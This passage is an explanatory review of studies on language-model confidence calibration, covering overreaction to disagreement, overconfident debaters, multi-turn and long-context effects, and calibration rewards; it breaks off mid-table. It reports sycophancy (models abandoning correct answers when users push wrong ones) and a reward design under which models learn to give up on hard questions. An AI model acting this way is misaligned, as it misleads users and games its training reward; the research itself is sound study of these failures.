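All three models whose confidence could be measured reacted far too strongly to disagreement, but about as much as they should have to agreement. OpenAI did not expose o1-preview's token probabilities, so that model's confidence is unknown. These results come from the 2025 preprint, and a journal version has since appeared.

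The exact ratios warrant some caution because they divide by the change that Bayes' rule calls for. When the adviser's accuracy is 50%, that change is zero and the ratio is undefined. When the change is very small, the ratio can be enormous. The switching thresholds do not have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

Unlike the other models, GPT-4o changed its answer after opposing advice almost as often when it could see that answer as when it couldn't. Without advice, seeing the answer cut its changes of mind from 35.2% to 0.7%. After disagreement with a visible answer, GPT-4o's confidence was 25 points below the Bayesian figure, while Gemma 3 27B's was within a point of it. If both models were tested only with their answers visible, GPT-4o would look submissive and Gemma well calibrated, even though both overreacted when their answers were hidden.

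A small DeepSeek chat model with 7 billion parameters could not use the advice. It performed near chance on questions about latitude, so the researchers asked it which of two numbers was divisible by 8. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%), and the adviser's stated accuracy made no significant difference. A model needs some ability to follow the prompt before it can be tested for bias.

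In further experiments on Gemma 3 12B, attributing the visible answer to another model removed its effect. Gemma changed 33.2% of answers when they were visible and 31.3% when they were hidden. This fits the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found with chat templates. Copying doesn't explain why a visible answer is so persuasive, because when the researchers replaced Gemma's answer to an easy question about even numbers with a wrong one, Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time.

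### Two debaters who both expect to win

In a debate with one winner, the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. If one side puts its chance at 80% and the other at 75%, the total is 155%, so at least one of them is too confident. Over many debates, the average stated chance across both sides should be 50%, regardless of the debaters' strength or who judges. Researchers can therefore measure overconfidence without deciding who won.

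Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates between ten models on six policy questions. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on winning.

| Setting | Average bet after opening | After closing |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Identical models | 64.1% | 75.2% |
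| Identical models, told their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended at least 75% confident of winning. Prasad and Nguyen call this logically impossible, which is slightly too strong. Each model had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so both could have had some reason to be optimistic in a particular debate. The averages are better evidence of overconfidence, because well-calibrated bets would average no more than 50% even with this private information.

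The bets may still exaggerate the models' confidence, because the prompt told models to think of the bets as dollar amounts, and a gambler offered even odds might stake a lot on a 55% chance. However, when models were told the odds, the same wording produced an average bet of exactly 50%, so they could evidently use the scale as a probability.

Debates between identical models also allow a fairer comparison of confidence, since neither side is stronger. Average opening confidence was 76.7% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 56.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 43.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each average comes from only 12 bets.

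The debaters grew more confident while Gemma overreacted to disagreement, but their situations differed. The debaters knew that their opponents had to disagree, so only the quality of the arguments, not the disagreement itself, should have affected their confidence. They also saw more of their own case in every round, and seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence even without any argument for it. When the prompt told the debaters to consider why their opponent might win, their confidence rose by only about 3 points during the debate.

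### Calibration from one turn to the next

A model's calibration can also change during an ordinary conversation. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a model a question, then tried to persuade it to change its answer. They calculated a separate ECE for each turn, which they call ECE@T. The table shows the results on trivia questions.

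| Model | Token-probability ECE, turn 1 | Turn 2 | Stated-confidence ECE, turn 1 | Turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.064 | 0.264 | 0.220 | 0.417 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.241 | 0.334 | 0.436 | 0.582 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.102 | 0.155 | 0.264 | 0.309 |

Llama's token probabilities were well calibrated at first, but after persuasion its confidence was far above its accuracy. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The researchers chose their persuasive messages at random, so a challenge gave no evidence about whether the model's answer was right. Any model that gave the challenges much weight was bound to lose accuracy.

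Confidence should rise when the user gives useful hints. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, had models guess a secret object or city as clues accumulated. They measured whether confidence rose with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of turns where the later confidence is higher − pairs where it is lower) ÷ all pairs

Confidences of 30%, 50%, 40% and 70% over four turns make six pairs. Five go up and one goes down, so τ is (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

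In the city game, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence had an average τ of −0.07, so it did not tend to rise as the clues came in. P(True) reached 0.20. The best result, 0.69, came from a new method of asking whether the clues ruled out every other answer. This suits a game where a lucky guess can be right before the clues justify it. On quiz questions that had a single answer from the start, stated confidence reached 0.52, nearly as high as the new method's 0.54. How well stated confidence follows the evidence therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

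### Signals that move in opposite directions

A single message can raise one measure of a model's confidence and lower another. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tracked several measures through the same short conversations. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for Qwen2.5 7B on 200 trivia questions.

| User's second message | Stated confidence | Token-probability confidence | P(True) |
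|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −10 | +14 | +1 |
| Says the answer is correct | −10 | +14 | 0 |
| Says it is wrong and gives a wrong answer | −17 | +2 | −26 |
| Says it is wrong and gives the right answer | −15 | +9 | 0 |

Stated confidence fell even when the user agreed, so criticism cannot be the only cause. Tran attributes the fall to the number of turns. Token-probability confidence probably rose because a model assigns higher probability to words it has already written. It also rose after a repeated request in three of four other models, but not in Mistral 7B.

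The fall in stated confidence was much less widespread. In Phi-4, all four messages raised stated confidence. A product that issued a warning whenever stated confidence fell would therefore do so when a user agreed with Qwen2.5 7B, but not when a user contradicted Phi-4.

Whether calibration seems to improve also depends on how confidence is measured. After the user argued for a wrong answer, the ECE of Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38, while that of its token probabilities rose from 0.23 to 0.41. The first change is hardly an improvement, since average stated confidence fell from 28% to 10% while accuracy fell from 59% to 44%. Zhang, Li and colleagues, also using trivia questions, found that the ECE of the same model's stated confidence rose after persuasion. The two studies used different prompts and persuasive messages, so it remains unclear whether persuasion raises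 or lowers the ECE of this model's stated confidence.

Tran also separated the user's attitude from the information in the message. Qwen2.5 7B had first answered 119 of the 200 questions correctly and 81 incorrectly.

| User's second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
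| Gives the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Says the answer is wrong and gives the right one | 65 | 15 |
| Gives a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Says the answer is wrong and gives a wrong one | 0 | 30 |

When the user objected without explaining why, the model dropped most of its right answers but corrected few of its wrong ones. When the user named the right answer, the model corrected most of its wrong ones, whether or not the user also called its first answer wrong. When the user named a wrong answer, the model dropped 77 of its right answers, but only 30 if the user also called its first answer wrong.

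### Pleasing the user or overweighting contradiction

One possible explanation for these results is that preference tuning teaches models to give way to the user, because people tend to reward agreement. Another is that models give too much weight to anything that contradicts their answers, whoever it comes from.

Several results favour the second reading. If sycophancy alone explained the behaviour, models should overreact to agreement too, but Kumaran and colleagues found that agreement changed confidence by about the right amount. The advice in their experiment also came from another model, not the user. They suggest that preference tuning may still have caused the oversensitivity to disagreement by making models defer to other agents in general, but they did not test base models.

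*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of an opinion coming from the user by comparing a model's estimates when the same prompt included no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's opinion. Suppose a model puts the chance that a negotiation succeeds at 60% with no opinion, 66% when a third party expects success and 75% when the user does. The first 6 points of the increase could be a reasonable response to an opinion, and the other 9 are there because the opinion is the user's.

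Atwell and colleagues found such an extra shift towards the user across several models and three tasks: forecasting conversations, judging morality and judging what a culture accepts. This is evidence of a tendency to please, but it is not conclusive, because a user may know more about the situation than an unnamed third party and a model could reasonably allow for that.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested both readings in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026), using two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and the Terra and Luna versions of GPT-5.6. They took exam questions the models had answered correctly and added a claim that a specific wrong option was right. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but an apparently credible source had much more influence than either. When the user and a more trustworthy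 source backed different wrong options, the models that changed their answers usually chose the source's option.

Shapira and colleagues then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. If models gave way to win approval, they should have done so less when the user would not see the answer, but there was little difference. However, both prompts said that only factual correctness counted, which may have weakened any tendency to please. A habit learned from people's ratings could also persist when there is nobody to please.

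P(True) provides some evidence that Qwen2.5 7B can go along with a user without changing its judgement. In the 30 cases where the model gave up a right answer after the user argued for a wrong one, its P(True) fell by 85 percentage points on average. The model gave a wrong answer and, when asked, rated it as very unlikely to be true. However, the P(True) question may have led the model to give the user's message less weight.

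Both readings can be partly right. Models respond too strongly to claims in general and give some extra weight to the user's. Of these studies, only the one by Kumaran and colleagues compared models' confidence with the Bayesian standard after both agreement and disagreement, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. Results on newer models show that they follow contradicting claims from many sources, but don't show that they weigh contradiction more heavily than agreement.

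Making a model firmer against users can also make it resist good corrections. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestions came from a credible source, Opus 5 still adopted only 27% of them, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%. Prompts warning models against deferring to the user also made them less willing to follow reliable sources.

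Some models accept most good corrections and reject nearly all bad ones. In Tran's trivia test, Phi-4 accepted corrections to 50 of its roughly 60 wrong answers, and lost only 8 of its roughly 140 right answers when the user argued for a wrong one. Qwen2.5 7B accepted a similar share of corrections but lost a quarter of its right answers. Phi-4 may have recognised the right answer when the user gave it, in which case its advantage would reflect its knowledge as much as how it weighs disagreement.

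## Does a longer context improve the combination or distort it?

"Context length" can mean the size of a model's context window, which is the most text it can take in at once. It can also mean how much of that window a prompt fills, for example with ten reviews or a thousand. Or it can mean how much text unrelated to the current question has built up during a long session.

The case for a longer context is mostly statistical. Suppose 55% of a town's residents favour a new bridge. Opponents will outnumber supporters in about 13% of random samples of 100 residents, but in less than 0.1% of samples of 1,000. A model that reads 1,000 opinions should therefore identify the majority view more reliably than one that reads 100.

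A longer context may distort the combination because the model may skip most of a long list of opinions or give too much weight to whichever comes first. Text that isn't evidence can also influence the model's answer or confidence.

### What a larger window costs in training

Training a model to use a larger context window may make it worse at answering without extra text. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained small models of 20 to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of books, changing only the window, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Scores on language-understanding tests and multiple-choice questions rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens, then fell.

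The researchers suggest that a model has less need to learn a fact if the surrounding text supplies it. They also prove that a longer context window can lower the minimum a model must store for a given accuracy but never raise it, since the model can always ignore the extra text. The proof doesn't show that real models store less.

In a second experiment, Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were fine-tuned on questions that each came with eight documents. Only the number of documents on the right subject varied. Training with more relevant documents made the models better at using documents that supported the right answer, but worse at answering without documents and easier to mislead with documents that supported a wrong answer.

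### Finding the majority among 2,000 items

*Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested whether 15 models could tell which of two labels was more common in a list of 2,000 short items, 1,100 with one label and 900 with the other. The labels were simple, such as whether a text was positive or whether "java" meant a programming language or a place. The researchers kept only items that two of the models had labelled correctly when given one at a time.

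A model that labelled every item and counted would almost never fail, even if it got only 90% of the labels right. It would count the majority label 0.9 × 1,100 + 0.1 × 900 = 1,080 times on average, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 13.4. For the wrong label to win, the count would have to fall 80 below this average, or six standard deviations. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is about one in a billion.

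The models did far worse. The researchers put each list in seven orders, none of which changes the right answer. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Accuracy over all orders | Gap between best and worst order, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 40 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 75.2% | 50 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2% | 47 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.2% | 51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.0% | 90 |
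| GPT-5.4 nano | 58.1% | 70 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models generally did best when the majority's items came first, and more than half of them did worst when those items were in the middle. Every measured gap between the best and worst of the seven orders was at least 40 points. Picking the best and worst orders exaggerates the gap, since guessing alone would produce a gap of roughly 25 points with about 30 runs per order.

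The order effect was already visible with 100 items and tended to grow as the list did. Adding items also made the prompt longer, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of more items from that of a longer prompt. But the models' written reasoning suggests that they stopped going through all the items. They mentioned nearly every item when there were 100 or 200, but fewer than 20% of them when there were 2,000. Qwen3.6 35B was right in all 18 runs where it mentioned all 2,000 items, compared with 71% of the runs where it mentioned less than a quarter of them.

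Telling the models to process every item, or to count in groups, did not consistently help. Smaller batches may work better. In *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), where models chose promising materials from a list, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose almost nothing after the first 100 entries when given the whole list. Position mattered much less when the list came in small batches.

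### When position matters

Position matters much less when only one document holds the answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on sets of 20 documents, with the one containing the answer placed in five different positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 6.8 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. A model can find one document without reading the other 19 closely, but it has to read the whole set closely to find a majority.

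*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which models had to solve a maths problem surrounded by other text. When the problem was in the middle of about 8,000 tokens, one Qwen model was right only 4% of the time. Repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models within 4 percentage points of their accuracy when it appeared only at the end. At 64,000 tokens, repeating it fully restored accuracy in only two of four models, so length itself seems to have done some harm.

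The favoured position also varies. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), models received five records of which convention others had used, three for one convention and two for another. When the two minority records were the newest, a 14-billion-parameter model ranked the minority's convention first 96.3% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter model 82.1% of the time. Favouring recent records makes sense if conventions change, but not if the order is arbitrary. According to *MGAL* (2026), models were worst at finding words and paragraphs in the middle of a document, but most were best at filling in a missing sentence there.

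An opinion's position can matter even in a short list. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (2025) describes a test with nine positive film reviews and one negative one. In all four model sizes, the reviews' influence differed significantly when the negative one came first or last rather than in the middle. By contrast, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found that position had no consistent effect on summaries of much longer lists.

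### Answers that change after debate and reading

Long inputs can also change a model's own position. In November 2025, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured this by asking models the same questions before and after four activities:

- **Debate.** Two models argued opposite sides of a safety question or moral dilemma.
- **Persuasion.** One model tried to change the other's mind over ten rounds, using a set technique such as citing facts or appealing to empathy.
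- **Reading.** A model read and summarised a political work, cut off at 80,000 words.
- **Research.** A model searched the web for material about the same work and wrote a report.

The reading and research tests used 51 political questions and 14 works, half conservative and half progressive. The researchers recorded which of two opposing statements a model chose and what it did in a related task. For the question on immigration, for example, the model used software tools to approve or deny entry at a border checkpoint. Another model judged which position the action implied.

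The table shows the percentage of stated answers that changed, then the percentage of actions that changed. The persuasion column covers arguments based on facts.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
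| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

GPT-5 changed its stated answers most after debate, while Grok 4 changed most after reading. The debate figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions, because the researchers chose questions on which models disagreed. Models' actions did not always follow their stated answers. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 40.0% of its actions but only 24.9% of its answers. Research had less effect than reading, perhaps because the research agents kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books.

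To test the effect of length, Geng and colleagues had four commercial models read 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens of two conservative and two progressive works. With the conservative works, longer extracts generally changed more answers, and the share of changed answers was still rising at 80,000 tokens. With the progressive works, answers usually changed early or not at all. A longer extract also contains more arguments, so length and content changed together.

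The models' starting answers partly explain the difference between the two sides. GPT-5 initially gave the conservative answer to only 11 of the 51 questions, so a conservative work could change 40 answers and a progressive one could change 11. Claude Sonnet 4 changed an average of 27.5% of its answers after reading a conservative work and 9.3% after reading a progressive one.

Some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. The researchers tested whether the shifts differed from zero, not whether they exceeded the changes that come from asking the same question again. GPT-5 changed only 2% of its answers after three of the works, so its answers must be fairly stable. Inconsistency alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 31.4% it changed after *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a conservative policy programme. Grok 4 changed at least 13.7% of its answers after every work, so inconsistency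 could account for more of its changes.

### Is a change after reading a fault?

Political books contain arguments, and a good argument is a reason to change one's mind. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* also describes examples in a prompt as accumulating evidence, which fits the view that models update their beliefs in response to the context.

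But these changes don't look much like good updating. Several of the works are famous, such as Machiavelli's *The Prince*, and were probably in the models' training data already. Reading them again would provide little new evidence. The direction of the changes was also too predictable. By the rules of probability, a belief before reading should equal the average of the beliefs one might have afterwards:

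P(claim) = sum over possible texts of P(text) × P(claim after reading that text)

A reader who knows that a book is conservative expects conservative arguments. Only arguments stronger than expected should move the reader to the right, and weaker ones should move the reader to the left. In the experiment, reading a work consistently moved stated answers towards that work's side.

The researchers also tested whether the relevant passages caused the changes, using ten questions and three conservative works. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the original texts, and still changed 90% when the researchers hid the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question. They conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than specific information. However, the ten most relevant sentences alone changed 76.7% of the answers, so a large change doesn't require a long text.

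In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), Geng acknowledges that it is unclear which beliefs should change and which should stay fixed. Having models read works from both sides, in both orders, could help clarify this. A model that weighed the arguments should give about the same answers either way. But even a reasonable change of position could be a problem for a user who wants a neutral summary of a debate, if it affects how the summary describes each side.

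### Unrelated text and confidence in the same solution

Irrelevant text can affect a model's answer. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (April 2026) placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before olympiad mathematics problems. The problems stayed the same, so this is one of the few experiments that vary the amount of text without adding evidence.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after the plays | Reasoning tokens, alone | Reasoning tokens, after the plays |
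|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

Every model reasoned less and got fewer problems right. The largest reduction in the study was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash on science questions that followed an unrelated exchange with a user. Mathematical lemmas and proofs had much the same effect as Shakespeare's plays on the two models tested, so the mismatch in subject was not the cause.

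When text was added to the problem, the models mostly cut the checking they did after their first candidate answer. On easier problems, Qwen3 32B wrote its first candidate answer after 797 tokens with the problem alone and 698 with added text, while its total reasoning fell from 3,421 tokens to 2,375.

To see whether confidence changed too, the researchers took solutions that Qwen3 32B had written without added text and removed the last 64 tokens of reasoning. They had the model rate its confidence in each partial solution in different contexts, then repeated this with only the first half of each solution. The table shows how often the model chose the highest rating, "Almost certain".

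| Text before the problem | Nearly complete solution | First half of solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 38.0% |
| 128 unrelated tokens | 68.0% | 50.3% |
| 16,000 unrelated tokens | 90.4% | 57.8% |
| Earlier conversation about another problem | 78.4% | 48.6% |

The solutions were identical, so the extra confidence came from the surrounding text. That confidence could explain why the models checked less, although the unrelated text might have affected the two separately. The researchers did not compare the ratings with accuracy, so the result doesn't show which context made them better calibrated.

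When Rodionov and colleagues told Gemma to check everything again but left the unrelated plays in the context, its accuracy rose only from 67.0% to 68.3%. When they also removed the plays, it reached 71.8%, close to its original 72.7%. Qwen3.5 27B recovered less, reaching 69.3% without the plays.

### Confidence during long agent tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. Its context grows as it works, but much of the new text is evidence it has found. In *Last Step Matters* (August 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues had five open models state their confidence at every step of difficult research tasks.

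Halfway through their attempts, the agents' average confidence was 77%, although only 31% of the attempts would succeed. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) had fallen from 0.463 to 0.342. At both points, the ECE equals the gap between average confidence and the success rate, so the agents were not underconfident in any of the groups used to calculate it.

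Confidence also became much better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones. Its average AUROC was about 0.60 halfway through the task and still below 0.70 at 90%, but reached 0.85 at the end. Compared with its average over the first 70% of the task, final confidence was 15 points higher in successful attempts and 6 points lower in failed ones.

The researchers attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. An agent looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador might start with ambassadors, then switch to the school's famous pupils. Its confidence in the abandoned search tells us little about the final answer. On one set of tasks, 87% of attempts included at least one switch, with an average of 8.5 per attempt. Before the last switch, stated confidence was almost unrelated to success, but soon afterwards it was moderately related.

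Coding tasks fit this explanation. Agents switched less often in these tasks, perhaps because their earlier changes to files limited what they could do next. Halfway through, the AUROC of stated confidence was already between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

Agents gave more useful ratings when their contexts were longest, while unrelated text made Qwen3 32B more confident for no good reason. The two results are compatible because the agents had gained evidence and settled on an answer by then. For research tasks, Li, Yu and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish, then restarting if its confidence is low. Using similar resources, this produced more correct answers than interrupting the agent whenever its confidence dropped.

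### Calibration at different lengths

Few studies measure calibration at several context lengths, and most of the closest alternatives vary the content as well as the length. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) tracks token-probability confidence through long answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) of that confidence rose from about 0.2 near the beginning to above 0.5 near the end. By then, the model was working from a long stretch of its own text, including any mistakes, so context length may not have caused the increase.

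*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models with contexts of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All but one became less accurate with the longer context, and the exception did badly at both lengths. Most models also invented more answers about things that were not in the documents. The rate rose from 3% to 12% for GLM 4.5 Air and from 42% to 54% for Llama 3.3 70B. Failing to admit that an answer is missing matters for calibration, but the study reports no figures for confidence.

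A cleaner test for opinions would keep the same reviews in the same order, add different amounts of unrelated text, and measure both the model's verdict and its confidence. Developers' release reports are little help, because none of those listed in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) includes a calibration metric for any context length. The list covers models from GPT-4V to GPT-5.5 and the Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families, among others.

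## Can training produce calibrated confidence?

Ordinary instruction tuning tends to make models overconfident. The cause could be post-training itself or only what it rewards. If the reward is the cause, developers should be able to get calibrated confidence by rewarding calibration. Researchers have tested this since at least 2024, mostly on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

### Why a reward for right answers is not enough

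Reinforcement learning for mathematics and reasoning often uses a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model's answer has a chance p of being right, and the model states a confidence of q. Its expected reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

When the reward depends only on correctness, a model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.6 whether it writes "60%" or "99%" after its answers, so training does not correct a habit of writing high numbers. Researcher Mehul Damani says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* that the standard approach "gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty".

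One remedy is to penalise the squared gap between confidence and outcome, which is what the Brier score averages. The penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong, so its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. If p is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for writing "60%" and 0.33 for writing "90%". A score is called a proper scoring rule if stating the true probability gives the best expected result.

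The penalty has a flaw when used alone. With honest confidence it comes to p(1 − p), which is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong as well as for one that is certain to be right. A model could avoid the penalty entirely by answering "Unknown" to everything with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore subtract the penalty from the reward for a right answer. The best expected reward is then

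p − p(1 − p) = p²

The expected reward always rises with p, the answer's chance of being right, so training still rewards accuracy. Raising p from 50% to 60% increases the expected reward from 0.25 to 0.36.

The penalty must not be weighted too heavily. If it counts double, the best expected reward from a real attempt is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving up on hard questions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) showed that this happens in practice. Tan, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with different rewards on a version of HotpotQA with some passages removed. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several passages. The table shows the model's accuracy.

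| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers minus a logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it punishes confident errors so harshly that giving up yields a higher reward than trying whenever p is below about 65%. The damage also depended on the data. Doubling the squared-error penalty hardly changed accuracy on one set of maths problems but reduced it to almost zero on another.

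Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence slightly more than underconfidence, or the reverse. After training, Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B generally erred towards whichever was penalised less. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on one maths set, where many replies had an invalid format. Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence.

### The same base model with two rewards

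Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, once with the ordinary reward and once with the squared error subtracted from it. They tested both trained models on HotpotQA and on six sets of questions from other subjects.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six other tests: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
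|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because more of the answers were right. The model had not become better at judging its answers. Its ECE and Brier score both equalled its error rate, and its AUROC was 0.50, exactly the results a model would get by writing "100%" after every answer. On the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed, the ECE rose.

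The RLCR model also had instructions to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number. The analysis helped, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was still only 0.09, and adding the analysis to the other model only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. In a separate run on maths problems, the ECE was 0.26 with the ordinary reward and 0.10 with RLCR, at almost the same accuracy.

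This is good evidence that post-training does not inevitably make models overconfident. Both versions started from the same base model and learned from the same questions, and one ended up well calibrated on them. The result is weaker evidence about preference tuning, where there is often no right answer to check the model's confidence against.

### Scoring every number a model might write

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the squared error without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question and starts to write its confidence. At that point it assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100, and ConfTuner scores all of them:

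loss = sum over numbers i of P(i) × (outcome − i/100)²

Suppose the answer is wrong, so the outcome is 0, and the model gives "90" a probability of 0.7 and "20" a probability of 0.3. The loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.58. Moving all the probability to "20" would lower it to 0.04. Over many questions, the model minimizes its loss by putting all the probability on the number closest to the true chance of being right.

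Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which took about four minutes on four graphics cards. The other four tests in the table cover school maths, trivia, questions with implicit reasoning steps, and common misconceptions.

| Model | HotpotQA: ECE before | After | Four other tests: average ECE before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
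| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |

The training improved all three models' calibration, but their ECEs on HotpotQA ended up further apart than before because Qwen2.5 7B improved much less than the others. RLCR brought the base version of the same model to an ECE of 0.03 on a similar set, so Qwen's poor result reflects this method or this starting point, not a limit on what the model can learn.

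### Numbers that a model rarely writes

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that a model produces, so it has few chances to reward low confidence if the model rarely states it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Even when their answers were wrong, they mostly stated one of a few high values.

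In a simplified model of the training, the push towards a given number is

its probability × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

If an answer has a 40% chance of being right, writing "40%" gives an average reward about 0.30 higher than writing "95%". But if a model writes "40%" only once in a thousand responses, the training signal favouring it is only about 0.001 × 0.30 = 0.0003. After RLCR training, Qwen3 8B still used few distinct confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

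Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, widens the range of numbers before reinforcement learning begins:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times.
2. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own outcome. If 60% of the responses are right, a right one gets 80% and a wrong one gets 30%.
3. The researchers draw equal numbers of responses for each target, because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0% or 100%.
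4. The model learns the target confidence from all these responses, but learns the reasoning and answers only from the right ones.

The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B after training on maths problems, averaged over eight maths tests and eight tests of other subjects.

| Further training | Maths: accuracy | ECE | Other subjects: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
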